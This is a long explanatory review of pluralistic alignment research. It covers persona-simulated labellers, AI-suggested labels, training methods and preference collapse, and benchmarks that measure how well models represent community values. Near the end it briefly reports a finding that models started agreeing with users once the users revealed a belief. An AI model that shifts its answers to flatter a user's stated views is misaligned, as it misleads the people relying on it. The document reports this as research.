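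The human check has a similar limitation. Castricato and colleagues asked 80 people to imitate 20 of the simulated users, four people to each, and compared their choices with the models'. Agreement with GPT-4 was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So the participants and GPT-4 made similar guesses about what, say, a religious retired farmer would want, but the guesses weren't checked against the choices of real people who fit the description. Any stereotypes the participants and GPT-4 share would raise their agreement.

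### How personas misrepresent groups

Researchers can detect such stereotypes when they have answers from real members of the groups. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used an online study in which people decided whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The researchers gave three models 10,000 such dilemmas and asked them to answer as contrasting personas, such as "a conservative person" and "a progressive person".

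For each of nine features, a score measures how strongly it sways the choice. A score of 0.3 for youth means that the young character survives 30 percentage points more often than the old one. The distance between two groups combines the nine differences:

distance = √(Σ (score for group 1 − score for group 2)²)

Among the human participants, conservatives and progressives hardly differed, and age and gender mattered most. GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart, on a measure where two groups that differ by 0.1 on every feature are 0.3 apart. The conservative persona favoured people of high social status, while the progressive persona reversed the model's usual preference and favoured people of low status. No human group in the data showed that reversal. A developer who used these personas as labellers would introduce a political conflict that the human participants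 didn't have.

Kim and colleagues tested models that are now old (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2), used only one wording for the personas, and asked about driverless cars, which are an unusual subject. Llama 2's results are especially weak, because it gave a clear answer to only 7% of the dilemmas when assigned a conservative persona. But *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) found a different failure on ordinary political opinions, by comparing simulated South Koreans with a human survey. The simulated groups' answers differed from those of the corresponding human groups by 29 percentage points on average. In 110 comparisons between groups, the simulation got the direction of the difference right 49 times, reversed it 51 times and produced a tie in the other ten. Shrinking exaggerated differences would not repair data like these, because about half of the differences are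 in the wrong direction.

Demographic traits may contain too little information. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Hu and Collier, who found that traits such as age, gender and education explained less than 10% of the variation in most subjective labelling tasks. This fits the small group differences in DIVE. A model that has to write something distinctive about "a woman over 60" will probably rely too heavily on the little information these traits provide. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) reports that adding demographics to a prompt did not consistently improve overall performance and could move errors from one subgroup to another.

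*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that descriptions of a person's values predicted survey answers more accurately than demographic descriptions did. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) grouped labellers by value profiles that a model had inferred from their past judgements. These groups predicted people's judgements far better than the same number of demographic groups did. Both results support starting from answers about values, as PLURAL does.

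However, PLURAL's pipeline still gives the model a demographic profile as well. In one published example, the profile describes an Indian man over 60 with little schooling who lives in a town of 100,000 to 500,000 people, but the model turned him into a rice farmer whose family has worked the same village's land for generations. The advice he supposedly prefers, switching to a crop that needs less water, may well follow from his survey answers, but the village seems to come from the model's idea of an elderly Indian with little schooling.

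Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that giving every Indian user the typical Indian answer stereotypes them, while ignoring national tendencies treats everyone like the model's default user. Keeping individual respondents in the dataset helps, because a developer can see that Aishah's neighbour gave the opposite answers. But the experiments involved training one model per country and judging it against a national average. Zhao and colleagues warn developers against basing every answer on a user's demographics. This suggests using survey data to widen the range of values a chatbot can express, and choosing among them based on what the user says.

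Another precaution is to ask several personas and trust them less when they disagree. Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, build a panel of four for each country from World Values Survey data: a young, a middle-aged and an older group, plus a national profile. Suppose the panel's average answer differs from the model's default. Under simple assumptions, the best fraction of that shift to apply is:

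fraction = Δ² / (Δ² + τ²/N)

Δ is the shift needed to match the country's real preferences, τ² is the variance among the personas, and N is their number. With Δ = 1 and four personas, the fraction is 80% if the variance is 1 and 50% if it is 4. Nobody knows Δ in advance, so the method uses a practical rule that behaves similarly. On crash dilemmas from 20 countries, it reduced the distance from human preferences by 10–24% for six models and by 3% for a seventh. The formula assumes that the personas' errors are independent, but if all four come from a model with a misconception about Vietnam, they can agree closely and all be wrong.

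Simulated people also tend to be less accurate on divisive questions and for unusual respondents, where accuracy matters most for a pluralistic dataset. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) reports that they did best on questions with little disagreement and for respondents with common patterns of answers. Many researchers don't define whom their simulated people represent. Of the 63 studies that *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviews, 27 targeted an undifferentiated "general population", and only 22 explicitly discussed representativeness.

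### Letting a model make the first draft

A developer could keep human labellers and have a model suggest labels for them to correct. But people may accept the suggestions, and their disagreement would then disappear. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, tested this with 18 volunteers and 30 surveillance-style videos. The volunteers marked when events began and ended, named them, and flagged each as normal or abnormal. Each person labelled five videos with a model's suggestions and five without.

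Suggestions cut the average time per video by 23%, from 190 to 146 seconds. Agreement between labellers rose from 0.62 to 0.67, where 1 means identical labelling. They converged mostly on when events started and stopped. Entropy, which measures how widely labels are spread, barely changed for event names (1.18 to 1.17) and fell slightly for the normal/abnormal flag (0.64 to 0.60). The labellers left only 24% of the suggestions unchanged and reversed the flag on 32%.

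The model may still have influenced what the volunteers regarded as an event. They changed the limits or names of suggested events, or split and merged them, but never deleted one. Gutiérrez and colleagues say their small study doesn't prove that all meaningful disagreement survived.

A larger experiment had a worse outcome. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) collected over 7,000 labels from 410 people on subjective tasks. Suggestions from a language model made the labellers more confident but not faster. They adopted the suggestions so often that the distribution of labels changed significantly. Language models scored higher when they were evaluated against the resulting labels.

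Differences between the two tasks may explain some of the contrast. Drawing time segments on a video is laborious, so a rough draft saves work that has little to do with values. When a task consists almost entirely of making a judgement, a suggestion saves effort mainly by replacing that judgement. For preference data, a developer could let models handle work such as formatting and translation, and ask for each person's choice before showing any suggestion. Leaving a random share of items without suggestions would show how much the suggestions had shifted the labels on the rest.

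### A survey answer is not a request to a chatbot

Even a perfectly accurate survey of people's beliefs about life wouldn't settle what they want an assistant to say. Aishah may believe that children should care for their parents and still want a chatbot to set out her options without telling her what to do. PLURAL can't record that wish. Its instructions tell the model to "take sides" and not to appear neutral, so each pair contains two firm recommendations. A model trained on such pairs could learn to be opinionated in general, as well as to express particular opinions.

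Survey wording is another source of error. *LKValues* (2026), which describes a dataset for Sri Lanka, reports that many people rated "political freedom" as not very important when asked directly, but supported it more strongly when a question described a concrete situation. The paper suggests that the term was unfamiliar. If a model had turned the direct answers into training pairs, it might have marked replies that defended political freedom as dispreferred.

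The model can also be wrong about which reply expresses a value. *Value Portrait* (2025) describes 80 items that a model wrote to express particular values. In data from real people, 47 of the items correlated significantly with at least one value, but often not the intended one.

Researchers could avoid some of this by asking people about AI directly. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses the statements about AI behaviour that PRISM's participants wrote. But these statements average only 40 words and probably reflect whatever came to mind first. PRISM also lacks the reach of the IVS.

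Researchers could test PLURAL's central assumption more directly and fairly cheaply. They could put the survey questions to a few hundred people, generate pairs of replies from each person's answers, and some weeks later ask the same people to choose between the two replies without knowing which one the pipeline had labelled as preferred. Agarwal and colleagues came close by also asking their evaluators which response matched their own values. But those evaluators had not answered the survey questions behind the training data, and the paper reports only their judgements about their countries. Adding a third reply that explains both options would show how many people want a recommendation at all.

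## What happens to a model trained on such data?

A dataset can preserve the differences between communities, but a developer still has to decide how a model will use them. There are four main approaches:

| Approach | What it needs | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each community | Training data from every community | A training run per community, and a way to decide which model each user gets |
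| One model that follows a description in its prompt | Training examples under many different descriptions | Someone has to write an accurate description of each community |
| A reward model that learns groups or individuals | Many labels from each group or person, with identifiers | More labelling, then further training to turn the scores into answers |
| A general model that consults small community models | Text or other data from each community | Running all the small models for every request |

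Agarwal and colleagues trained separate models on PLURAL, using about 18,000 examples each for India and Brazil. Separate training would help most in the countries furthest from a model's default values, but it is also hardest there because, as Dao-Sy and colleagues point out, those countries generally have the least preference data, computing power and access to vendors.

A single model that follows descriptions avoids the repeated training, but it usually needs training to follow them, as CoSAlign's model did with safety configs. Agarwal and colleagues also tried a prompt alone, giving Llama a country's actual scores on the nine GLOBE dimensions. They tested it against those same scores, and it often did no better than with a neutral prompt.

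A reward model that learns the preferences of separate groups or individuals takes the labeller as an input along with the response. For the two groups with opposite views about the 82-year-old mother, it could learn that response A leads by 2.2 for one group and trails by 2.2 for the other, instead of learning a single pooled lead of 0.32. The developer still has to decide whose scores the chatbot should be trained to maximise. MaxMin-RLHF, for example, favours whichever group is worst served.

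### Who rated, and how the researchers used the ratings

The choice of labellers is only one of the decisions that shape a trained model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied both the labellers and the technical settings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot replies on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. The prompts concerned gender, and the replies came from a model without safety filtering so that some would be objectionable.

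About three people rated each of the 1,761 replies, and their scores differed in 85% of cases. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than White participants. These group differences come from a statistical model of ordered ratings, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating, not how many points apart the ratings were. People within a group also disagreed a good deal, with agreement about toxicity of only 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

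Ali and colleagues then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the ratings. They mostly used DPO, but they also tried group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, a reward function scores them, and each score is compared with the group's average:

advantage of response i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

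Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

A judge model, GPT-4o mini, scored the trained models' answers. The table shows the differences in percentage points, averaged across the seven models:

| | Comparison | Toxicity | Emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who rated | Women instead of men | −3.5 | |
| | Liberals instead of conservatives | | +4.9 |
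| | White instead of Black participants | | +4.6 |
| Technical choices | Five-point scale instead of two options | −4.4 | |
| | All ratings instead of a majority vote | −8.4 | |
| | DPO instead of GRPO | −13.9 | +5.5 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that technical choices had stronger effects than who did the rating. That holds for how disagreement was handled and for the training method's effect on toxicity, but the rating scale mattered about as much as who did the rating. Part of the scale's effect may come from the amount of data, because the two-option version left out all the neutral ratings.

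Conservatives rated the original replies as more emotionally aware than liberals did, yet models trained on conservatives' ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. This may be because generous labellers approve weaker replies, which the model then learns to produce. But the scores reflect GPT-4o mini's standard, which the researchers had checked against expert judgements. Conservative and Black participants did not score the models trained on their own groups' ratings, and might have liked them better.

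Compared with the untrained models, training on every rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points and training on the majority vote reduced it by 15.8. The paper's figure of "53%" more reduction comes from this comparison. However, training on the average rating reduced toxicity by 22.9 points, nearly as much as keeping every rating, even though an average also hides disagreement. An average still gives dissenters some influence, since ratings of 2, 2 and 5 average to 3, while a majority vote records 2. The gain may therefore come from letting dissenters move the label rather than from preserving the disagreement itself. Training only on replies with full agreement reduced toxicity by just 3.9 points, but it also discarded most of the data.

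To compare DPO with GRPO, the researchers trained models to be less toxic and more emotionally aware at the same time. DPO reduced toxicity by 15.9 points and GRPO by 2.0. This is evidence about one dataset and one setup, since the Community Alignment team had shifted models' values with both methods. When DPO targeted toxicity alone, it reduced toxicity by 24.3 points. Adding emotional awareness as a second aim shrank that reduction by about a third and did not significantly improve emotional awareness.

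All these tests measure success on scales that are the same for everyone. A less toxic model may be better for most users, but lower toxicity doesn't show that the model represents more of their views.

### Consulting community models

A developer can keep each community's views in a separate small model instead of putting them all into one. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with six copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, each trained on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news or Reddit. When a user asks a question, each community model writes a comment. A larger model, which needs no retraining, then uses the comments in a way that depends on the kind of pluralism the developer wants.

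For Overton pluralism, the larger model receives all the comments and combines them into one answer. For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested perspective and bases its answer on that one. For distributional pluralism, it reads one comment at a time and gives a probability for each possible answer. The system then averages the probabilities, weighting each community by its share of the population:

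P(answer) = Σ w_i × P(answer given comment i)

Suppose three communities make up 50%, 30% and 20% of a population, and their comments lead the model to recommend taking the mother in with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. The average, weighted by population share, is 0.61. A developer could change the shares to match another population without training anything.

People judged the new system's Overton answers more pluralistic than those of ChatGPT prompted to reflect diverse values in 63% of cases, and less pluralistic in 17%. Yet with ChatGPT as the larger model, the system's answers covered only about 29% of the values that ValuePrism lists for a situation, up from 19% for the best alternative. The larger model loses some views when it combines the community models' comments. On average, the final answer reflected only 51% of those comments, and about a third of its sentences contained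 material that no community model had supplied.

The gains in steering were smaller on survey questions. ChatGPT matched the most common answer of a given US group 53% of the time on its own and 56% with the community models. Feng and colleagues measured distributional pluralism by the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's answers and a country's survey answers, where 0 means identical distributions. Adding the community models reduced ChatGPT's distance from 0.44 to 0.32. Across models, the improvement was largest for the United States and smallest for Nigeria, which fits the fact that the community models draw mostly on American sources.

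The design makes such gaps easier to repair. Adding one model trained on descriptions of African cultures reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by a further 6.7% on average, without worsening the results for unrelated countries. However, every request requires running the whole pool of models. Feng and colleagues argue that a few small models add little computation to that of a very large one, but a developer serving hundreds of communities would need some way to choose among the models.

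### Adapting a model without retraining

*Demographic Pluralism*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), does without newly trained community models. To estimate how a country would answer a question, it works as follows:

1. A language model chooses the traits that matter for the question. Age and gender always count, and education, religion and ethnicity are optional.
2. Software combines the traits into groups and estimates each group's size from public statistics. If 20% of people are over 60, half are women and 30% are graduates, it estimates that 3% are female graduates over 60. This assumes that the traits are independent, which they often aren't.
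3. After removing implausible groups, a language model writes a persona for each remaining group and several different perspectives that its members might hold.
4. A model gives a probability for each answer under each perspective. Software averages these within each group and then across the groups.

Writing several perspectives avoids treating all older women, for example, as if they agreed. Across four models and two sets of questions, the method's answers were 8–26% closer to real survey answers than Modular Pluralism's. But weighting the groups by size, which should help if the model predicts each group well, did slightly worse overall than counting all groups equally. Wu and colleagues found larger errors for the larger groups, which may explain this.

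The method was also compared with models trained on real survey answers to other questions. The trained models' distances ranged from 0.22 to 0.54, and the untrained models' from 0.27 to 0.29. Training gave the best single result but did worse on the other three models, so a developer who has survey data should try both.

Dao-Sy and colleagues checked whether their method, which uses panels of four personas for decisions about car crashes, responds to the country it is given. On a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the panels reduced the distance from human preferences by about 0.09. Substituting the profile of a random or very different country increased the distance by at most 0.003. On a 14-billion-parameter model, the reduction was about 0.07 and the increase about 0.02. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on having the right country. Less extreme decisions score better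 on the distance measure, so a method can improve its score for every country by making the model less one-sided.

### Training a model to match a range of answers

Ordinary fine-tuning usually presents one good answer to each request. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on many answers from the same source. They assembled more than 40 data sources covering over 90 tasks, including individuals' opinions, chatbot preferences, poems and random numbers, and held some sources back for testing.

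Each training example starts with a description of the source, followed by a series of its outputs in random order. If the source is a person, the outputs might be her answers to survey questions. The model has to predict each answer from the description and the answers before it. For the first answer it has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over the answers that people who fit the description give. As more of her answers appear, it can adjust its predictions to her.

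The training objective rewards accurate probabilities. If 70% of people answer A and the model gives A a probability p, the average loss is:

loss = −0.7 ln(p) − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. If the model gives A a probability of 0.99, the loss rises to 1.39, because the other 30% of answers get a probability of only 0.01. Minimising this loss therefore doesn't push the model to always give the majority answer, as maximising a score can.

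The table compares models' answers with survey answers from many countries. It uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, the square of the distance used above, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Lower is better:

| | After pretraining | After ordinary post-training | After Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
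| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Much of Spectrum Tuning's advantage comes from avoiding the damage that ordinary post-training does. Across 21 comparisons on seven datasets, Spectrum Tuning did better than the pretrained model in ten, matched it in ten and did worse in one. Predictions for individual people improved less. On World Values Survey questions, Gemma predicted a person's answer correctly 42.6% of the time after Spectrum Tuning, 42.1% after pretraining alone and 40.4% after ordinary post-training.

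The resulting models generally did worse than ordinary post-trained models on tests of general ability and often ignored instructions such as "in five words", so they are not ready-made chatbots. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving one excellent answer and representing many answers may require different models. A Spectrum-tuned model could still help build a dataset, for example by writing candidate responses. On 22 tasks with many valid answers, Spectrum-tuned Gemma gave an average of 40 different valid answers in 100 attempts, compared with six for the ordinary version.

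### Why the country models were so alike

In PLURAL, models trained separately for each country differed much less than the countries did. Agarwal and colleagues measured the average gap between each pair of countries on the nine GLOBE dimensions, then the same gap between the models trained for them. The countries were 0.494 points apart and the models trained with DPO only 0.089, so DPO kept about 18% of the variation. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses kept 23% after one pass through the data, the same as for DPO, and 30% after two. More than half of the difference between 18% and 30% therefore appeared with the second pass.

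The five models started as identical copies of Llama, so training created all the variation between them rather than erasing differences that were already there. The question is why they picked up so little of the variation in the data.

One simple explanation is that training stopped early. Suppose every model moves the same fraction f of the way from its starting point to its country's profile. The difference between any two models is then f times the difference between their countries:

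model a − model b = f × (country a − country b)

With f = 0.18, the models keep 18% of the variation, and each model's error should also fall by 18%. The actual errors fell by 16–28%, roughly as predicted. The explanation is incomplete, because the models moved away from their countries on humane orientation. The measure may also limit the reduction in error to less than 100%, because PLURAL's data come from a survey of the public and GLOBE's from middle managers.

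Agarwal and colleagues favour the alternative explanation that current post-training methods reduce diversity. They cite research on a related problem, in which a single model's answers to the same prompt become more alike.

### How optimisation can favour the majority

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) set out one mechanism in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. Even a 51% majority gives one response a slightly higher score, and a model trained only to maximise the score would produce that response every time. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model, called a KL penalty, softens this. For two possible answers, the best solution under the penalty is:

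P(A) / P(B) = (P₀(A) / P₀(B)) × e^((r_A − r_B) / β)

P₀ is the original model's probability, and β is the strength of the penalty. Take the case where 70% of people would take the mother in, so that A has a lead of about 0.85. The trained model would recommend A this often:

| Penalty strength β | Original model gives A 50% | Original model gives A 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 38% |
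| 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.8% |

Only one of the six results matches the population. The minority answer almost disappears with a weak penalty, while a strong one makes the trained model keep the original model's preferences, whatever they were. DPO optimizes the same objective, so it has the same problem, even if the dataset keeps every vote and the reward model is perfect.

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse" and attribute it to the KL penalty. Other papers attribute it to the reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to maximising the average reward, with the penalty only counteracting the collapse. In planning tasks, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity kept falling without a penalty, and that a penalty preserved some of it.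 *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that no fixed penalty can prevent collapse if the gap in rewards is large enough. The formula is consistent with all of these findings, because the reward gap favours the leading answer while the penalty pulls the model back towards its starting point, which may be diverse without resembling the population.

If the objective causes the problem, changing it should help. Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied output, so that the best solution matches the 70/30 split. In experiments with two small models, this change reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) instead splits the penalty into two parts, one controlling variety and the other closeness to the original model. Its method worked best between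 the standard setting and exact proportional representation. Giving the majority some extra weight can help when disagreement comes from labelling errors, so the right setting depends on how much of the disagreement is real.

### Evidence that the training data matter too

The mechanism is sound as mathematics, but real models can lose variety before preference tuning starts. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured this in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and used embeddings to measure how much the answers differed. The Think version had learned from reasoning examples written by two other models, and the Instruct version from a broader mixture. These are the average changes across 15 tasks, as percentages of the pretrained model's variety:

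| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

DPO removed little variety from Think, which had little left, and much more from Instruct, so the effect of a training method depends on the earlier training. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the variety, but their answers were much less reliable.

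Karouzos and colleagues recommend collecting example answers from more than two models. Their results suggest that this may mainly delay the loss of variety, since both versions ended with about the same amount. More sources may also add little variety in values, because the 21 models in the YouGov comparison mostly leaned the same way.

Some loss of variety is harmless or even useful, because training removes wrong answers. When only correct answers were counted, the loss that remained ranged from under 10% of the original loss on one coding test to 83% on a test of following instructions. Most questions about values have no answer key, so this calculation isn't possible for them. On PRISM's prompts, Think lost 78% of its variety by the embedding measure, yet an automatic test still found many contradictions between its answers. Those could be different views expressed in similar language,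 or simple inconsistency. The embedding measure doesn't show which views disappeared.

The cause of the missing variation in PLURAL is still unclear. These findings concern variation between one model's answers, whereas PLURAL's models varied too little from each other. Supervised fine-tuning preserved more variation than DPO in PLURAL but caused most of the loss in Think. Both results are possible because supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate its examples, and PLURAL's examples differed by country. A researcher could test whether early stopping or the training objective was responsible by training the country models for longer and with several values of β. If the gaps between the models kept growing towards the gaps between the countries, early stopping would explain much of the missing 82%. If they levelled off at different points depending on β, the training objective would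 be the more likely cause.

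## How is a model tested against a community's values?

Testers compare a model's answers with people's answers, but the comparison has to fit what the developer says the model can do. They need different evidence to judge a reply that sets out several views, a reply written for one community, and a thousand answers to the same poll question.

### Evidence for each form of pluralism

For Overton pluralism, the tester needs to know which views people hold and how many of them the model's reply includes. Wu and Bodhwani define two measures:

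coverage = views in the reply that people hold / all views that people hold

validity = views in the reply that people hold / all views in the reply

Suppose members of a community hold four views about the 82-year-old mother: take her in, find a care home, pay for help in her own house, or have the siblings take turns. A reply that includes the first three, plus two that nobody there holds, has a coverage of 75% (three of the community's four views) and a validity of 60% (three of the reply's five). Without the validity measure, a model could improve its score by listing as many views as possible.

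Sorensen and colleagues concede that the Overton window is hard to define in practice, which makes it difficult to list the views a reply should represent. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from people's own opinions on 60 questions. Its test, OvertonBench, groups people with similar opinions into clusters and counts how many clusters a reply represents. In the automated version, as described in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), a judge model predicts on a five-point scale how well the reply would represent each person. A cluster counts as represented if its average score is above 4.

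In a study of 1,208 people representative of the United States, eight models had average scores between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 means every cluster was covered. DeepSeek V3 scored highest. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the automated scores and human judgements, so the judge model seems good enough to compare models, though not to replace people. The score measures only coverage, so it doesn't penalize a model for including views that nobody holds.

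For steerable pluralism, testers need to show that an instruction moves the model towards the people it describes. Wu and Bodhwani subtract one distance from another:

gain = distance(default answers, group's answers) − distance(steered answers, group's answers)

Suppose 30% of a community would take the mother in. A model recommends this 60% of the time by default, and never when told to answer as that community would. Its answers have changed a lot but are no more accurate, because they went from 30 points too high to 30 points too low. Testers should also include questions on which groups barely differ, to check whether the model produces differences that don't exist.

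For distributional pluralism, testers compare how often the model and the population give each answer. One common measure is total variation distance:

TV = ½ × Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

P(y) is the share of the model's answers that choose option y, Q(y) is the share of people who choose it, and the sum runs over all the options. The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the model and the people have no answer in common. With only two options, the distance is the gap between the two shares for option A.

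### How a good score can hide errors

Wu and Bodhwani's example of two equal groups, whose preferences a model reverses, shows what this distance can miss:

| | People who choose A | Model's answers that choose A | TV distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Group 2 | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Both together | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Reporting each group's distance, or only the worst one, would show the reversal. The *Shared Task on Pluralistic Value Alignment Across China, Indonesia, and Sri Lanka*, a research competition, ranks entries by balanced performance, so a team can't make up for a poor result in one country with a good one in another.

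Estimates for narrower groups are less certain. If 25 members of a subgroup answer a question that divides the subgroup evenly, the standard error is 10 percentage points. A model that matched the subgroup's frequencies exactly would still appear to be off by about 8 points on average, because the sample differs from the subgroup. Wu and Bodhwani therefore want researchers to report each group's size and the uncertainty alongside the distance.

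A model can also have a small distance and still miss an opinion entirely. Suppose people split 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers. A model that gives those answers 70%, 30% and 0% of the time has a distance of only 0.1, although it never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. A model that gives them 80%, 15% and 5% of the time has the same distance but includes all three answers.

Total variation also ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a group answers "agree", a model that always answers "strongly agree" gets the same score as one that always answers "strongly disagree". Earth mover's distance corrects this by measuring how far along the scale the model's answers would have to move to match the group's. Differences between countries need a separate check, such as the one that found PLURAL's country models far more alike than the countries themselves. Wu and Bodhwani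 point to a recent measure, Cultural Divergence Preservation, that tests for both flattened and exaggerated differences.

### The main test datasets

Two datasets from 2023 established survey-based testing. OpinionQA (Santurkar and colleagues) uses US opinion surveys, and GlobalOpinionQA (Durmus and colleagues) extends the approach to other countries. Newer tests use other kinds of evidence. *CommunityBench* (January 2026) uses votes on Reddit comments. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) combines Reddit with Kialo, a site where users organise arguments for and against a claim. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Moral Dilemma Dataset. For *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), regional experts wrote questions about local law and custom.

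| Test | Human evidence | What the model does | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | US opinion surveys | Answers multiple-choice questions | Earth mover's distance |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Surveys from many countries | Answers multiple-choice questions | Jensen–Shannon distance |
| CommunityBench | Votes in 6,919 Reddit communities | Predicts votes, identifies communities, writes replies | Accuracy, Jensen–Shannon divergence, win rates |
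| PERSPECTRA | 762 opinions on 100 topics from Kialo | Counts and matches opinions, finds the majority side | Accuracy |
| Moral Dilemma Dataset | 51,776 verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas | Gives a verdict and a reason | Gap between shares of verdicts; variety of values |
| Pluralis v0.1 | Experts and raters in six Asian countries | Answers a question about an image | Share of unsafe or inappropriate answers |

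The scores published with these tests come from models released by early 2026 at the latest.

### Do survey answers predict anything else?

Wu and colleagues tested *Demographic Pluralism* on a version of GlobalOpinionQA with 2,088 questions and 131 countries. It has only 28,763 question-country pairs, about a tenth of those possible, so a model's average score depends on which questions were asked in which countries.

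Wu and colleagues tested four open models with up to 14 billion parameters. When the prompt only named the country, the Jensen–Shannon distance between the models' answers and the real answers ranged from 0.32 to 0.42. Telling the models to consider several viewpoints first clearly increased the distance for three of them and barely changed it for the fourth.

Scores like these depend heavily on how researchers get answers from the model. They can read the probabilities of the option letters, sample many answers, or have the model estimate the percentages, and Wu and Bodhwani warn that these methods are not interchangeable. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, measured how much such choices matter. He put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models, scaled the answers from 0 to 1, and averaged the squared differences between the models'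 answers and people's mean answers.

Libovický measured a distance of 0.009 between Americans and Britons, and 0.069 between Germans and Iranians, the most distant pair he compared. A Mistral model that explained its reasoning before answering was 0.022 from the Americans when he sampled its answers many times, but 0.188 away when he always took the most likely next token. A researcher could therefore report that the model resembles a neighbouring Western country, or that it is further from Americans than any two of the nations he compared are from each other.

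At its best settings by the first measure, Mistral gave average answers close to the Americans', but its answers to different questions were linked in ways that people's weren't. A test that scores each question separately can't detect this. People who want religion to play a larger role in society, for example, may more often say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated how strongly the answers to each pair of questions went together, first across respondents and then across the model's runs, and measured the distance between the two patterns. This distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between countries, but was 1.62 for Mistral at those settings.

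None of these methods shows what the model would write to someone asking for advice. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* describes PLURALEVAL, a test of open-ended replies. It breaks a crowd's written responses into claims and checks which ones the model's reply covers. Coverage fell once the user revealed a belief, apparently because the models started agreeing with the user. A survey question that doesn't mention the user's opinion wouldn't have exposed this.

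### Tests made from online discussions

CommunityBench includes both kinds of task. In each of its 12,149 examples, the model receives a description of a community and a post, usually with about four comments. It has to pick the comment the community liked best, or predict how the community's approval divides among them. In other tasks, it works out which community produced a pattern of votes, or writes a reply in the community's manner. Here are the results for four of the 17 models:

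| | Picks the favourite comment | Divergence from real votes (lower is better) | Agreement on the order (1 is perfect) | Identifies the community | Rating of written replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 0.136 | 0.15 | 82% | 206 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 0.113 | 0.01 | 29% | 812 |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 0.131 | 0.14 | 84% | 256 |
| Grok-4 | 37% | 0.114 | 0.17 | 82% | 479 |

Random guessing would pick a community's favourite comment about 25% of the time, and all four models did only slightly better. Accuracy was even lower for communities with few subscribers, which are the least likely to have their own dataset.

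DeepSeek-R1's results show that a model can do well on one measure and poorly on another. It had the lowest divergence of all 17 models, yet its ordering of the comments was almost unrelated to the real one. Predicting nearly equal shares for every comment could produce that combination. R1 was also the worst at identifying communities in the multiple-choice test, but its written replies were rated the best by far. The researchers limited output to 1,024 tokens, which could have cut R1 off before it finished reasoning and may partly explain these results.

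The writing ratings are open to bias because the judges were themselves language models (GPT-4o, Grok-4-Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash). They may have favoured fluent prose over the community's actual way of writing, and one of them was also one of the models being rated.

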